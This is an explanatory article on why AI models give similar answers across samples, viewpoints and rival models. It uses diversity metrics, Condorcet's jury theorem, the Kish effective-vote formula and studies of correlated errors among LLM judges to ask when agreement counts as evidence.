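# Robust reasoning or mode collapse in AI models that give one answer across viewpoints

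## What does it mean for an AI to reach one answer from many viewpoints?

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give much the same answer when a user repeats a question, asks the model to answer from a different point of view, or tries a competitor's product. Researchers have several names for this, some of which imply a judgment. The neutral term is *convergence*, which means that the same answer appears across samples, viewpoints or models, whatever the reason. Convergence is *robust agreement* when separate lines of evidence or reasoning each support the answer. It is *mode collapse* when a model puts nearly all its probability on one or a few answers although many would be acceptable. Readers cannot always tell the two apart from the answers alone.

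An invented example shows the difficulty. A town council is deciding whether to close its high street to cars, and an officer asks one AI assistant about it four times. Each time, the officer adds a *viewpoint prompt*, an instruction to answer as a given person, role, tradition or school of thought. As a shopkeeper, the assistant focuses on deliveries and passing trade; as a disabled resident, on the walk from the nearest parking bay; as an environmentalist, on exhaust fumes; and as an economist, on the consequences of a wrong decision. All four answers recommend a six-month partial closure. The officer tells the councillors that four perspectives agree.

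How much weight the agreement deserves depends on what produced it. The recommendation may simply be good. A partial closure removes some of the traffic and can keep a lane for deliveries and disabled drivers, and the time limit makes it easy to reverse. Each of the four people could therefore have their own reason to want it.

Or the four answers may rest on the same information. The assistant has no data about this street, and what it learned about traffic schemes in training is the same whichever role it plays. If the training text overstates how well such trials go, all four answers will contain the same error.

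The model may also have a default answer that the viewpoint does not change. "Try it for a while and review it" suits almost any local dispute, and a model could end four quite different openings with it. How much a viewpoint prompt changes seems to vary from model to model. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that had models write encyclopedia articles under different political personas, compared the section headings that each persona produced for the same subject. It scored their overlap from 0 (no headings in common) to 1 (identical headings). On the main topics GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 to 0.06, so the persona changed the whole plan of the article. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.77 to 0.98, so it followed nearly the same plan every time, in different words. A viewpoint prompt can also affect more than wording. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) found that a one-sentence instruction reorganises the relations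 among a model's internal representations, and that the change carries over into behaviour. But richer detail is weak evidence of a fresh judgement, because a model can add detail without changing its conclusion. In *More Is Not More* (2026), a comparison of opinions from simulated people, detailed personas added personal grounding and concrete behaviour to answers that had otherwise been abstract sociology.

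The remaining possible explanation is the prompt. If the officer pasted in a draft agenda that mentioned a trial, or asked for "a way forward that works for everyone", the prompt already contained much of the answer. More than one of these explanations can be true, since a partial closure could be both a sensible idea and the model's habitual one.

### How a model produces an answer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's example, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write, the program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities and draws again. This is called *sampling*. (Real systems work with tokens, which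 are words or pieces of words.) A model's answer is therefore one draw from a distribution over possible answers.

*Temperature* is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probability distribution before the program draws a word. The model first gives every word a raw score. The program then divides each score by the temperature and converts the results into probabilities that sum to one. *Large Language Models*, a chapter from an earlier draft of the same textbook, gives an example using the four words above. At temperature 1, the probability of "all" stays at 0.44. It rises to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, but falls to 0.27 at 10, close to the 0.25 it would have if all four words were equally likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the program picks the top word every time and repeats the same text, so a recurring answer at that setting is not evidence of robust reasoning.

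Raising the temperature reduces sameness less than one might expect, because it acts on one word at a time and the wording can vary while the idea stays the same. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a metaphor involving time. Under ordinary temperature sampling, the models repeatedly used rivers.

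The probabilities come from training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into four stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. The resulting *base model* continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. For example, an early GPT model told to translate "The small dog" into French produced "The small dog crossed the road." Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference tuning, people or another model choose the better of two responses, and training makes the chosen one more probable and the rejected one less so. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards correct answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. The three stages after pretraining are called *post-training*. They are meant to make some answers more probable and others less so, and some acceptable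 answers may become less probable as a result.

### Four levels of convergence

The simplest level of similarity is *intra-model repetition*, where one model gives similar answers each time someone asks the same thing. The council's case belongs to a second level, where one model gives similar answers when prompted with several viewpoints. The third is *inter-model homogeneity*, where different models give similar answers to the same prompt. The fourth is similarity among the people who use the models. For example, fifty councils might each consult the same assistant about their own high street and all end up with a six-month partial closure. *Homogenisation* is a loss of variety across a population, whether of models, texts or people.

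Convergence within a model does not imply convergence between models, or the reverse. Two models can each give the same answer every time, even though one model's answer differs from the other's. Models whose answers vary a good deal from draw to draw can still match each other closely if they spread their probability over the same few ideas. A model with varied answers would do the fifty councils some good even if each council asked only once, since different towns would receive different draws.

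### Measuring how alike answers are

Software can easily spot identical sentences, but paraphrases are harder to detect. The usual method starts with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a word or text as a point in space, so that "sweet" lies nearer to "honey" than to "soup". *Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two embeddings from the origin. To calculate it, one multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds the products, and divides by the product of the two points' distances from the origin. The toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in nearly the same direction and have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and have a similarity of 0. Some studies instead report cosine distance, which is one minus the similarity, as *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) does for marketing ideas. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026)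 measures intra-model repetition by averaging the similarity over pairs of samples from one model, and inter-model homogeneity by comparing samples from two different models.

Such averages do detect similarity that word counts miss. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared a base model from the open Olmo 3 family with a version post-trained for reasoning. On creative-writing prompts, the post-trained model's stories were more varied in wording (the score rose from 0.23 to 0.80) but more similar in meaning (the average distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

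Similarity scores are hard to interpret. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) applied the procedure from the "Artificial Hivemind" paper by Jiang and colleagues to its own data and found that average similarity was 0.2 lower for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o. The only practical conclusion was that diversity had increased to some degree. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tested four embedding models on solutions to math problems and found that cosine distance did not reliably detect a different approach beyond coarse surface differences.

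The alternative is to sort the answers into kinds and measure how evenly they spread. *Shannon entropy* does this by multiplying each kind's share p by the natural logarithm of p, adding up the results and reversing the sign. The exponential of the entropy is the *effective number of answers*, which *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) explains as the number of equally common types that would give the same diversity. Suppose the council's officer ran the question 100 times and got four different recommendations.

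| Partial closure | Full closure | Weekends only | No change | Entropy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.94 | 2.6 |
| 97 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 1.2 |

A plain count of the answers would be four in every row, but the effective number is close to one in the last row, where the officer has, for practical purposes, a single answer. Lowering the temperature also reduces the effective number. In the four-word example above, it falls from about 3.4 at temperature 1 to 1.2 at temperature 0.1.

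The diversity score depends on how researchers define the categories. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) collected stories beginning "Once upon a time", labelled each by attributes such as its location, and computed the entropy of the labels. A set of stories might score high on location and low on another attribute. In *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment of these measures, Leinster warns against attaching too much importance to a single number. The field has not settled on one measure either, and *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) found more than 40 in 167 papers.

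### When sameness is a fault

A *checkable question*, such as how many parking bays there are on the high street, has an answer that someone can verify. Answers to it should agree, because if two differ, at least one is wrong. Answers that agree may still all be wrong, and agreement is evidence of correctness only under certain conditions. The method can vary. In an example from Jain and colleagues, a model may count the divisors of 196 in different ways but should always get the same number.

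An *open question* has many acceptable answers. For example, the council might want a slogan for the new street or a metaphor for its newsletter. Uniform answers are a drawback here, because asking ten times produces no more ideas than asking once, and every other town with the same assistant gets the same slogan.

A *contested question* is a moral or political one on which informed people disagree, such as how much to inconvenience drivers for cleaner air. People also disagree about how a model should answer such questions. If it always takes one side, it may be pressing that side on millions of users. If it takes sides at random, two councils with the same problem can get opposite advice for no reason. If it sets out several positions in every reply, the replies resemble one another even though each contains disagreement. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, distinguishes diversity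 across responses from pluralism within a single response, and reports that current models lean towards the latter. A similarity score that only compares replies with one another would miss the pluralism within each reply.

Most real requests, like the council's, mix the three kinds, and what counts as a different answer depends on the kind. Jain and colleagues sort tasks into eight types, from questions with one verifiable answer to requests for advice or opinions. They asked people whether pairs of responses differed in a way that mattered. When AI judges were told which kind of difference was relevant to each task, their verdicts had a correlation of about 0.93 with the human ones, compared with roughly 0.8 for embeddings. For questions with one right answer, the correlation for embeddings was only 0.43. The study was small, with 22 annotators and 105 pairs.

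Dhingra looks at the purpose of a task instead of its type. The framework places outputs on a scale from homogeneity to heterogeneity, and which end is better depends on the purpose, in four "normative contexts". In the epistemic context, the aim is factual correctness, and variation counts as error or hallucination. In the interactional context, the aim is usefulness to the person asking, and variation is mostly welcome as creativity. In the societal context, the aim is fair representation, and uniformity is a failure because it leaves groups out of the output or reduces them to stereotypes. In the safety context, the aim is robustness, which means the same safe behaviour however someone phrases the request. Giving everyone the same answer is therefore good for safety but bad for fair representation, and training for one can damage the other. Dhingra cites research in which reward models,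 the scoring systems used in preference tuning, gave lower scores to African American English.

Several contexts usually apply at once. Dhingra gives the example of a person who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The medical facts and the refusal to suggest a dangerous dose should be the same every time, but the range of treatments offered should be wide. In the high street example, the parking count and the insistence on ambulance access should stay the same from every viewpoint. The layouts should vary, and the disabled resident's answer should contain more than the majority's plan with a ramp added. Four identical recommendations do well on the parking count and ambulance access, but badly on varying the layouts and giving the disabled resident a distinct answer.

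*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) likewise uses context to determine which differences matter. Dhingra acknowledges that the four contexts are not exhaustive and that the framework does not resolve conflicts between them. The framework also deliberately excludes the causes of variation or its absence. A council could use it to decide that four matching answers are unwelcome and still not know whether the model reached each one for a different reason or produced all four out of habit.

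## When is agreement evidence that an answer is right?

Agreement is easiest to assess as evidence when the answer can be checked. Suppose the council's officer needs to know whether the law requires a public consultation before the high street can close for six months. A lawyer could settle this yes-or-no question, but none is available, so the officer asks several AI assistants and accepts the majority answer. Whether this is wise depends on two conditions in a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785.

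### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem concerns a group that votes between two answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its conditions as competence and independence. Competence means that every voter has the same probability p of being right, and that p is greater than one half. Independence means that learning whether one voter is right does not change the probability that another is. For an odd number of voters n, the probability of a correct majority is then

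P(n) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up over every i greater than n/2.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i voters out of n, so each term is the probability that exactly i of them are right. Under the two conditions, P(n) rises toward 1 as the group grows, because the share of correct votes in a large group is usually close to p. If p is above one half, the majority is then very likely to be right. For example, if each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three, 84% in a group of five and 94% in a group of thirteen.

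If p is below one half, a larger group of independent voters is less likely to reach a correct majority. Five voters who are each right 40% of the time have a correct majority only 32% of the time. The threshold is lower when there are more than two answers and the most common one wins. Each voter then only has to choose the right answer more often than any single wrong one, so 40% is enough if three wrong answers are each chosen 20% of the time.

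AI systems already use this logic in a technique called *self-consistency*, in which a program samples one model many times on the same question and takes the most common answer. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that draws from one model under fixed settings are independent in the sense the theorem needs. But p here is the model's chance of being right on that particular question, which can be much lower than its overall accuracy. A model might be right on 70% of legal questions and still get the consultation question wrong in 80% of its draws, perhaps because it learned from out-of-date pages. With a hundred draws, the wrong answer would then be almost certain to win.

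### What shared evidence does to a vote

Different assistants can make the same mistake even though none of them sees the others' replies. The same is true of voters who have no contact with each other, because the same things may have influenced them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared circumstances such as a noisy room. For assistants, the obvious candidate is shared training text. If most web pages about street closures describe a law that Parliament has since changed, and one assistant gets the law wrong, the next is more likely to make the same error.

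Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the available text is reliable on nine questions in ten, and each assistant is right 75% of the time on those. On the tenth question the text is misleading, and each assistant is right only 25% of the time. Each assistant is still right 70% of the time overall, as before, but a majority of five is now right on 82% of questions instead of 84%. This small loss grows with the size of the panel. The majority of a thousand independent assistants would almost never be wrong, but here it is wrong on one question in ten, because a larger panel is more likely to be wrong on the misleading questions.

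This is a case of a more realistic jury theorem that the encyclopedia also describes, in which the accuracy of a very large group approaches the probability that the shared evidence favours the truth, plus half the probability that it favours neither side. If the shared evidence is treated as fixed, the voters are often independent given that evidence, but for some bodies of evidence they are no longer competent, because misleading evidence misleads most of them. Condorcet's conclusion requires both independence and competence. Each is plausible under some description of the problem, but they are hardly ever both plausible under the same one.

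The same limit applies to numerical answers. If the officer asks how far traffic will fall and averages the replies, errors in opposite directions tend to cancel, but a bias that all the assistants share stays in the average no matter how many the officer asks.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

The usual measure of the loss is the *effective number of votes*, the number of independent voters who would provide as much information as the correlated panel. The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it for samples whose members resemble one another.

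Score each voter 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and write v for the variance of that score. Let φ be the average correlation between two voters' scores. The share of the panel that is wrong is the average of k scores, and its variance has two sources. Each of the k voters contributes v, and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of different voters contributes φv. Dividing the total by k² gives a variance of v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. For n independent voters the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

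n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

When φ is 0, k voters count as k, and when φ is 1, they count as one. For values of φ between 0 and 1, n_eff rises with k but never exceeds 1/φ.

| Mean correlation φ | 5 voters | 20 voters | 100 voters | Ceiling (1/φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

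Even a modest correlation between voters makes most of a large panel redundant. At a correlation of 0.3, expanding a panel from five voters to 100 adds the equivalent of about one independent vote. Real correlations can be at least this high. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated that a panel of nine language models was equivalent to about two independent votes.

The Kish formula describes the spread of the vote but does not determine how often the majority is right. Sasahara and colleagues construct a panel in which all three advisers are right together 50% of the time, exactly two are right 30% of the time, and none is right the remaining 20%. Each adviser is therefore right 70% of the time. The correlation is about 0.52, so the formula gives 1.5 effective votes, yet the majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more than the 78% for three independent advisers. The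 errors in this panel overlap in a way that rarely makes the majority wrong. The effective number of votes is a good warning that a panel contains less information than its size suggests, but measuring the majority's accuracy requires an answer key.

### Five advisers who all agree

The officer has only a set of replies and wants to know how far to trust them. The officer can use Bayes' rule, which compares how probable the replies would be if the true answer were yes with how probable they would be if it were no. Suppose the officer starts at even odds and asks five assistants, each right 70% of the time, whether a consultation is compulsory. All five say yes.

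If the assistants are independent, each yes is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times as probable when yes is the right answer as when it is wrong. Multiplying five of these factors gives about 69, so starting from even odds, the odds that yes is right become about 69 to 1, a probability of 98.6%.

Now suppose there is a one-half chance that all five are repeating a single source, such as a much-copied web page, that is right 70% of the time. If the correct answer is yes, the probability of five yeses is ½ × 0.7⁵ + ½ × 0.7, or 0.434. If it is no, the probability is ½ × 0.3⁵ + ½ × 0.3, or 0.151. The odds in favor of yes are now only 2.9 to 1, a probability of 74%, compared with 2.3 to 1 from one assistant alone.

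The odds fall so far because unanimous agreement is itself evidence that the assistants share a single source. Assistants that repeat one source always agree, whereas five independent ones would all give the same answer only 17% of the time. Seeing them agree therefore raises the probability of a single source from 50% to 85%. If four had replied yes and one no, the officer could have ruled out a single source, and the odds on yes would have been 12.7 to 1, higher than after five yes replies.

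Even a much smaller chance that the answers share a single source weakens the evidence considerably. If that chance is one in ten, the odds that the answer is right after five yeses are 6.9 to 1. If it is one in a hundred, they are 32 to 1, which is still less than half what they would be if the answers were certain to be independent. People who take advice often overlook this and count correlated opinions as separate ones.

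Asking more assistants doesn't help either. With the one-half chance of a common source, the odds on yes peak at 3.2 to 1 after three matching replies and fall to 2.4 to 1 after ten.

### The paradox of unanimity

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analysed this effect, now known as the paradox of unanimity. Its simplest example is an imaginary Roman pot found in British soil, equally likely to come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test looks for a trace element found in British clay and gives the wrong result 30% of the time. However, 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element on purpose. Half of these pots are British and half are Italian, and both kinds test positive 90% of the time.

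The first few positive results make a British origin more probable, and after five in a row the probability reaches about 95%. Each further positive lowers it. An ordinary British pot would test positive twenty times in a row less than 0.1% of the time, while a contaminated pot would do so about 12% of the time. After twenty positives the probability of a British origin is about 62%, and it continues to fall towards its starting value of 50%.

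The paper applies the same calculation to police identity parades. Gunn and colleagues estimate from an experiment with eyewitnesses that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They assume that 1% of parades are flawed, for example because the suspect stands out, and that 90% of witnesses at a flawed parade pick the suspect regardless of guilt. Under these assumptions, the probability of guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one parade in ten thousand is flawed, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

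Under ancient Jewish law, the Sanhedrin, a court that tried most capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted a defendant whom every judge found guilty. Gunn and colleagues argue that this rule had a sound statistical basis, though they admit that judges who talk to one another are not independent and that the exact curves in their paper are probably wrong.

The paradox arises only if a fault produces agreement more reliably than the truth does and also destroys the evidence completely. If the contaminated test still distinguished slightly between British and Italian pots, the probability would dip and then climb again as results accumulated. Agreement is also suspicious only where independent advisers would probably disagree, so nobody should worry when five assistants name the same capital of France. If each of the officer's five assistants had been right 99% of the time, independent ones would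 have agreed in 95% of cases, and unanimity would have raised the probability of a single source from 50% to just 51%.

### How often independent advisers should disagree

Sasahara and colleagues calculate how much disagreement to expect from a panel that meets both of Condorcet's conditions. They count a panel as visibly split when at least two advisers are on each side, because a lone dissenter could simply be one adviser's slip. With k advisers (four or more), each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the probability of a split is

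P(split) = 1 − pᵏ⁻¹(kq + p) − qᵏ⁻¹(kp + q).

The first subtracted term is the probability that all the advisers, or all but one, are right, and the second is the probability that all, or all but one, are wrong. For 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the formula gives a split in about 61% of cases, even though the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. A user who takes a split as a sign of failure will therefore often distrust a very reliable answer.

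As the panel grows, a split and a correct majority both become almost certain, but at different speeds. If each adviser is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the chance of avoiding a split shrinks roughly as pᵏ for a panel of k advisers, and the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly as (2√(pq))ᵏ. These rates match when p = 4q, which is an accuracy of 80%. If the advisers are at least that accurate, a correct majority is more probable than a split at every panel size. If they are less accurate, a split eventually becomes more probable, first at 14 advisers when each is right 70% of the time and at six when each is right 60% of the time. This does not mean that the majority has become unreliable, because a split panel often still has a correct majority.

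The margin of a vote affects how likely the majority is to be right. Fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time have a correct majority 94% of the time, but when the vote is 8–6, the probability that the eight are right is 84.5%. If advisers are independent and equally accurate, only the margin matters, so an 8–6 vote is as strong evidence as two advisers who agree. How often advisers split doesn't show which side is right, because advisers who are right 10% of the time split as often as advisers who are right 90% of the time.

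These results cover ideal panels and simulations of correlated ones, and the paper does not test them on real models. They can still serve as a baseline for real panels. A real panel that splits less often than the formula predicts has what Sasahara and colleagues call a "dissent deficit". This may be a sign that its members' answers are not independent, but it may also mean that many of the questions were easy.

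### Independent routes to the same result

Vote counts don't show how each adviser reached an answer. Philosophers of science have paid more attention to this, under the heading of *robustness*. The philosopher Robert Hudson groups robustness arguments with Condorcet's theorem because both infer that something is real or true from the agreement of several sources. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes a long tradition of using several methods to "triangulate" on one result. If a tape measure, a laser and an old survey all put the high street at eleven metres wide, that figure is wrong only if three unrelated methods erred by the same amount. Wimsatt opens with an image from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wanted reasoning to resemble a cable of many slender fibres rather than a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link.

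The population biologist Richard Levins applied the idea to mathematical models in 1966, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every model of, say, a predator and its prey contains false simplifications. *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft, 2010) summarises Levins's method as showing that different but related models give the same result.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, doubted that agreement among models shows that a result is true. If all the models in a set agree on a result and one of them is known to be true, the result is true. If all of them are false, their agreement does not make the result true, and if nobody knows whether any of them is true, the result remains unproven. Models can also agree because they share an assumption, in which case more models with the same assumption add little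 evidence.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that a model is usually partly true, and that the aim is to find out what follows from the true part. If models that share the assumptions C but differ in their other assumptions (V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on) all lead to the result R, then R probably does not depend on which V the modeller picked. If the Vs cover every possibility, C alone is enough to produce R. Levins agreed that this cannot replace observation. Scientists still have to choose a plausible C and test its predictions.

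On this account, agreement supports the statement "if C, then R" but doesn't show whether C is true. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* explains that even support for the conditional requires the varied assumptions to be independent of each other, since replacing one simplification with a similar one rules out very little. *The epistemic value of independent lies* (2021) examines a defence of the method that treats the models' results as probabilistically independent, and concludes that the defence fails in most cases, if not all.

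In the four answers about the high street, the shared core that Levins described is what the assistant learned in training, and the part that varies is the viewpoint prompt. If the viewpoints really changed the reasoning, the matching answers show that the recommendation of a six-month trial does not depend on the viewpoint. Either a sound understanding of traffic or a habit of recommending trials would produce this agreement. Results from towns that have tried a partial closure could help distinguish these explanations in a way that a fifth viewpoint would not, because they are evidence about whether what the assistant learned is correct.

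### Questions with no correct answer

Everything above uses p, the probability of being right, and so assumes that a right answer exists. In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems.

Open questions do not meet that assumption. When models kept comparing time to a river, their agreement did not make it the right metaphor, and a vote over a hundred draws would only have discarded their other metaphors. The Kish formula does not apply either, because φ is a correlation between errors and a metaphor is not an error. Agreement can show which slogan or metaphor is most common, but that may be a reason to avoid it.

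Agreement is harder to interpret on contested questions, because philosophers disagree about whether moral and political questions have correct answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that jury theorems do not require moral realism, the view that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. Standards that a society has constructed would be enough if they existed before the vote. But even someone who believes in moral facts has no answer key from which to estimate p or φ, so nobody can show that the advisers are right more than half the time. If they are right less than half the time, their agreement counts against the answer.

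Sasahara and colleagues limit their framework in the same way. They write that whether two drugs interact has a true answer, whereas the fairness of a policy is typically a normative matter. A system that treats a contested issue as settled across millions of queries can hide legitimate disagreement from its users.

Some questions are contested partly because their loose wording mixes fact and value, and the officer can separate the two. Whether a partial closure would reduce exhaust fumes or shop takings is a factual question, and agreement between sources with different data is evidence about the answer. How much lost trade to accept for cleaner air is a question of value, and five assistants that give the same answer may only share a preference.

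## Do different models make the same mistakes?

The officer's five matching replies are weaker evidence if AI assistants often get the same questions wrong. Researchers have measured this on questions with checkable answers and found a lot of overlap, even between models from rival companies. Voting among models still improves accuracy on some kinds of problem, mainly those where the models that get it wrong give different answers.

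### Agreement on wrong answers

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It uses existing results from two public leaderboards. The leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

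HELM questions have three wrong options, so two models that both missed a question would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time by chance. The actual average was 60%. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to 12.7%, but the average was 42.3%. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than chance. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no stated link between them.

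But two models can share more mistakes than random guessing would produce and still have little else in common. Multiple-choice questions often include a tempting wrong option, and two models (or two students) that half understand the subject could both pick it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, even though more accurate models may pick the ones closest to the truth more often.

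In a third dataset, 20 models rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and 450 of the 1,800 combinations were also rated by hand. A model's error is its rating minus the human rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, since an unusual human rating shifts both models' errors in the same direction.

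Models from the same company shared more errors on both leaderboards, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM, and a shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for these links. When two models were both wrong on HELM, they gave the same wrong answer about 13.5 percentage points more often if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average than if both were average. Researchers in Tübingen, Hyderabad and Stanford also found more overlap among more capable models, using a measure that corrects for accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs*. This may be because better models no longer make careless mistakes, so their remaining errors are concentrated on questions where the usual sources are misleading or the answer key is wrong.

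### Nine judges, one thousand items

Kohli's panel of nine models, which was worth about two independent votes, shows how this overlap affects a majority vote. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "The shop is shut all day" contradicts "Customers are queuing at the till". A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

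Each of the nine models was right between 64% and 72% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which by the Kish formula makes their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

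When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one disagreed. But if nine models this accurate had made their errors independently, more than 99.9% of their unanimous answers would have been right.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. The Dawid-Skene method, which infers each model's typical errors from the votes alone, scored 70.7%, slightly worse than a plain majority vote. Weighting each model by its known accuracy scored 72.2%. Across four datasets, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected if the models' errors were independent. A method that used the correlations between models closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than the plain majority on another. Weighting can't recover the right label when all nine models choose the same wrong one.

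Choosing models from different companies also helped little. Error correlations were only slightly higher for pairs from the same family than for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Because company names predict shared failure poorly, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to predict it from how models reason.

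### Hard questions and shared errors

Some items are hard for everyone, which makes judges' errors look correlated even if nothing else connects them. Kohli allowed for this when he estimated what an independent panel would score. He sorted the items into three groups by how much the human annotators had disagreed, and recorded how often each model gave each label within each group. He then simulated a panel by drawing each model's vote independently at those rates and taking the majority, repeating this 10,000 times for each item. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time.

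That is 22 points better than the real panel, although both had the same error rates on the easy, medium and hard items. Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the gap to difficulty, or 13.5% when he used ten difficulty groups instead of three. In a second test, he shuffled each model's errors within each difficulty group. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, and none of the 10,000 shuffles produced a correlation as high as the real one.

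The method's weak point is its use of human disagreement to measure difficulty. An item may be obvious to people but hard for every model, and the method would then count the models' failures as shared error. Someone deciding whether to trust a unanimous panel doesn't need to know whether the cause is shared error or difficulty, since a tenth judge would probably fail on that item either way.

Numerical estimates separate random error from shared error more directly. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models gave rough estimates of unknown quantities. Each model's repeated answers scattered independently around its average, so averaging more samples removed the scatter. But the models' averages tended to miss in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 after the influence of extreme values was reduced. Pooling the models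 barely reduced this bias in three of the four test sets, whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of nearly four.

### How good is the answer key?

Kohli treats the annotators' most common label as the right answer. On 22 of the 51 items that all nine models got "wrong", fewer than half of the annotators had chosen that label. Across all 51, an average of 35% of the annotators agreed with the models, so many of these cases look more like minority readings than mistakes.

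Ambiguity cannot explain the whole result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, a test in which judges pick the better of two responses and the correct choice is fixed in advance, it was worth 1.99 votes.

Kohli also estimated that ten human labels per item are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, about twice as many as the nine models. The comparison favors the humans because he drew the ten labels at random from the pool of a hundred, which hides any habits that particular annotators share across items. He also used the majority view of the same hundred people as the answer key.

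The same problem affects *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), in which three models diagnosed why school pupils had gone wrong in maths tutoring sessions. The study measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another, but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the consensus of human coders. The models clearly share a way of reading the transcripts that people do not, but we can call it an error only if we trust the coders.

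Errors in the answer key matter most when models are accurate. If judges err independently on 5% of two-way choices and the key is wrong on 3% of them, nearly every judge is marked wrong on the same mislabelled items. This alone produces an apparent error correlation of about 0.33. If the judges were right only two times in three, the same key errors would barely affect the correlation.

### Models from the summer of 2026

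Models newer than Kohli's give a similar result. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench. Each model picked the better response 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so their three votes gave only as much information as 1.4 independent votes, and they failed together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, little better than one model alone. The errors of five small open models, each right about 66% of the time, had a correlation of only 0.20.

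On 300 pairs from a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the three newer models averaged 71%, and their majority vote scored slightly lower, at 68%.

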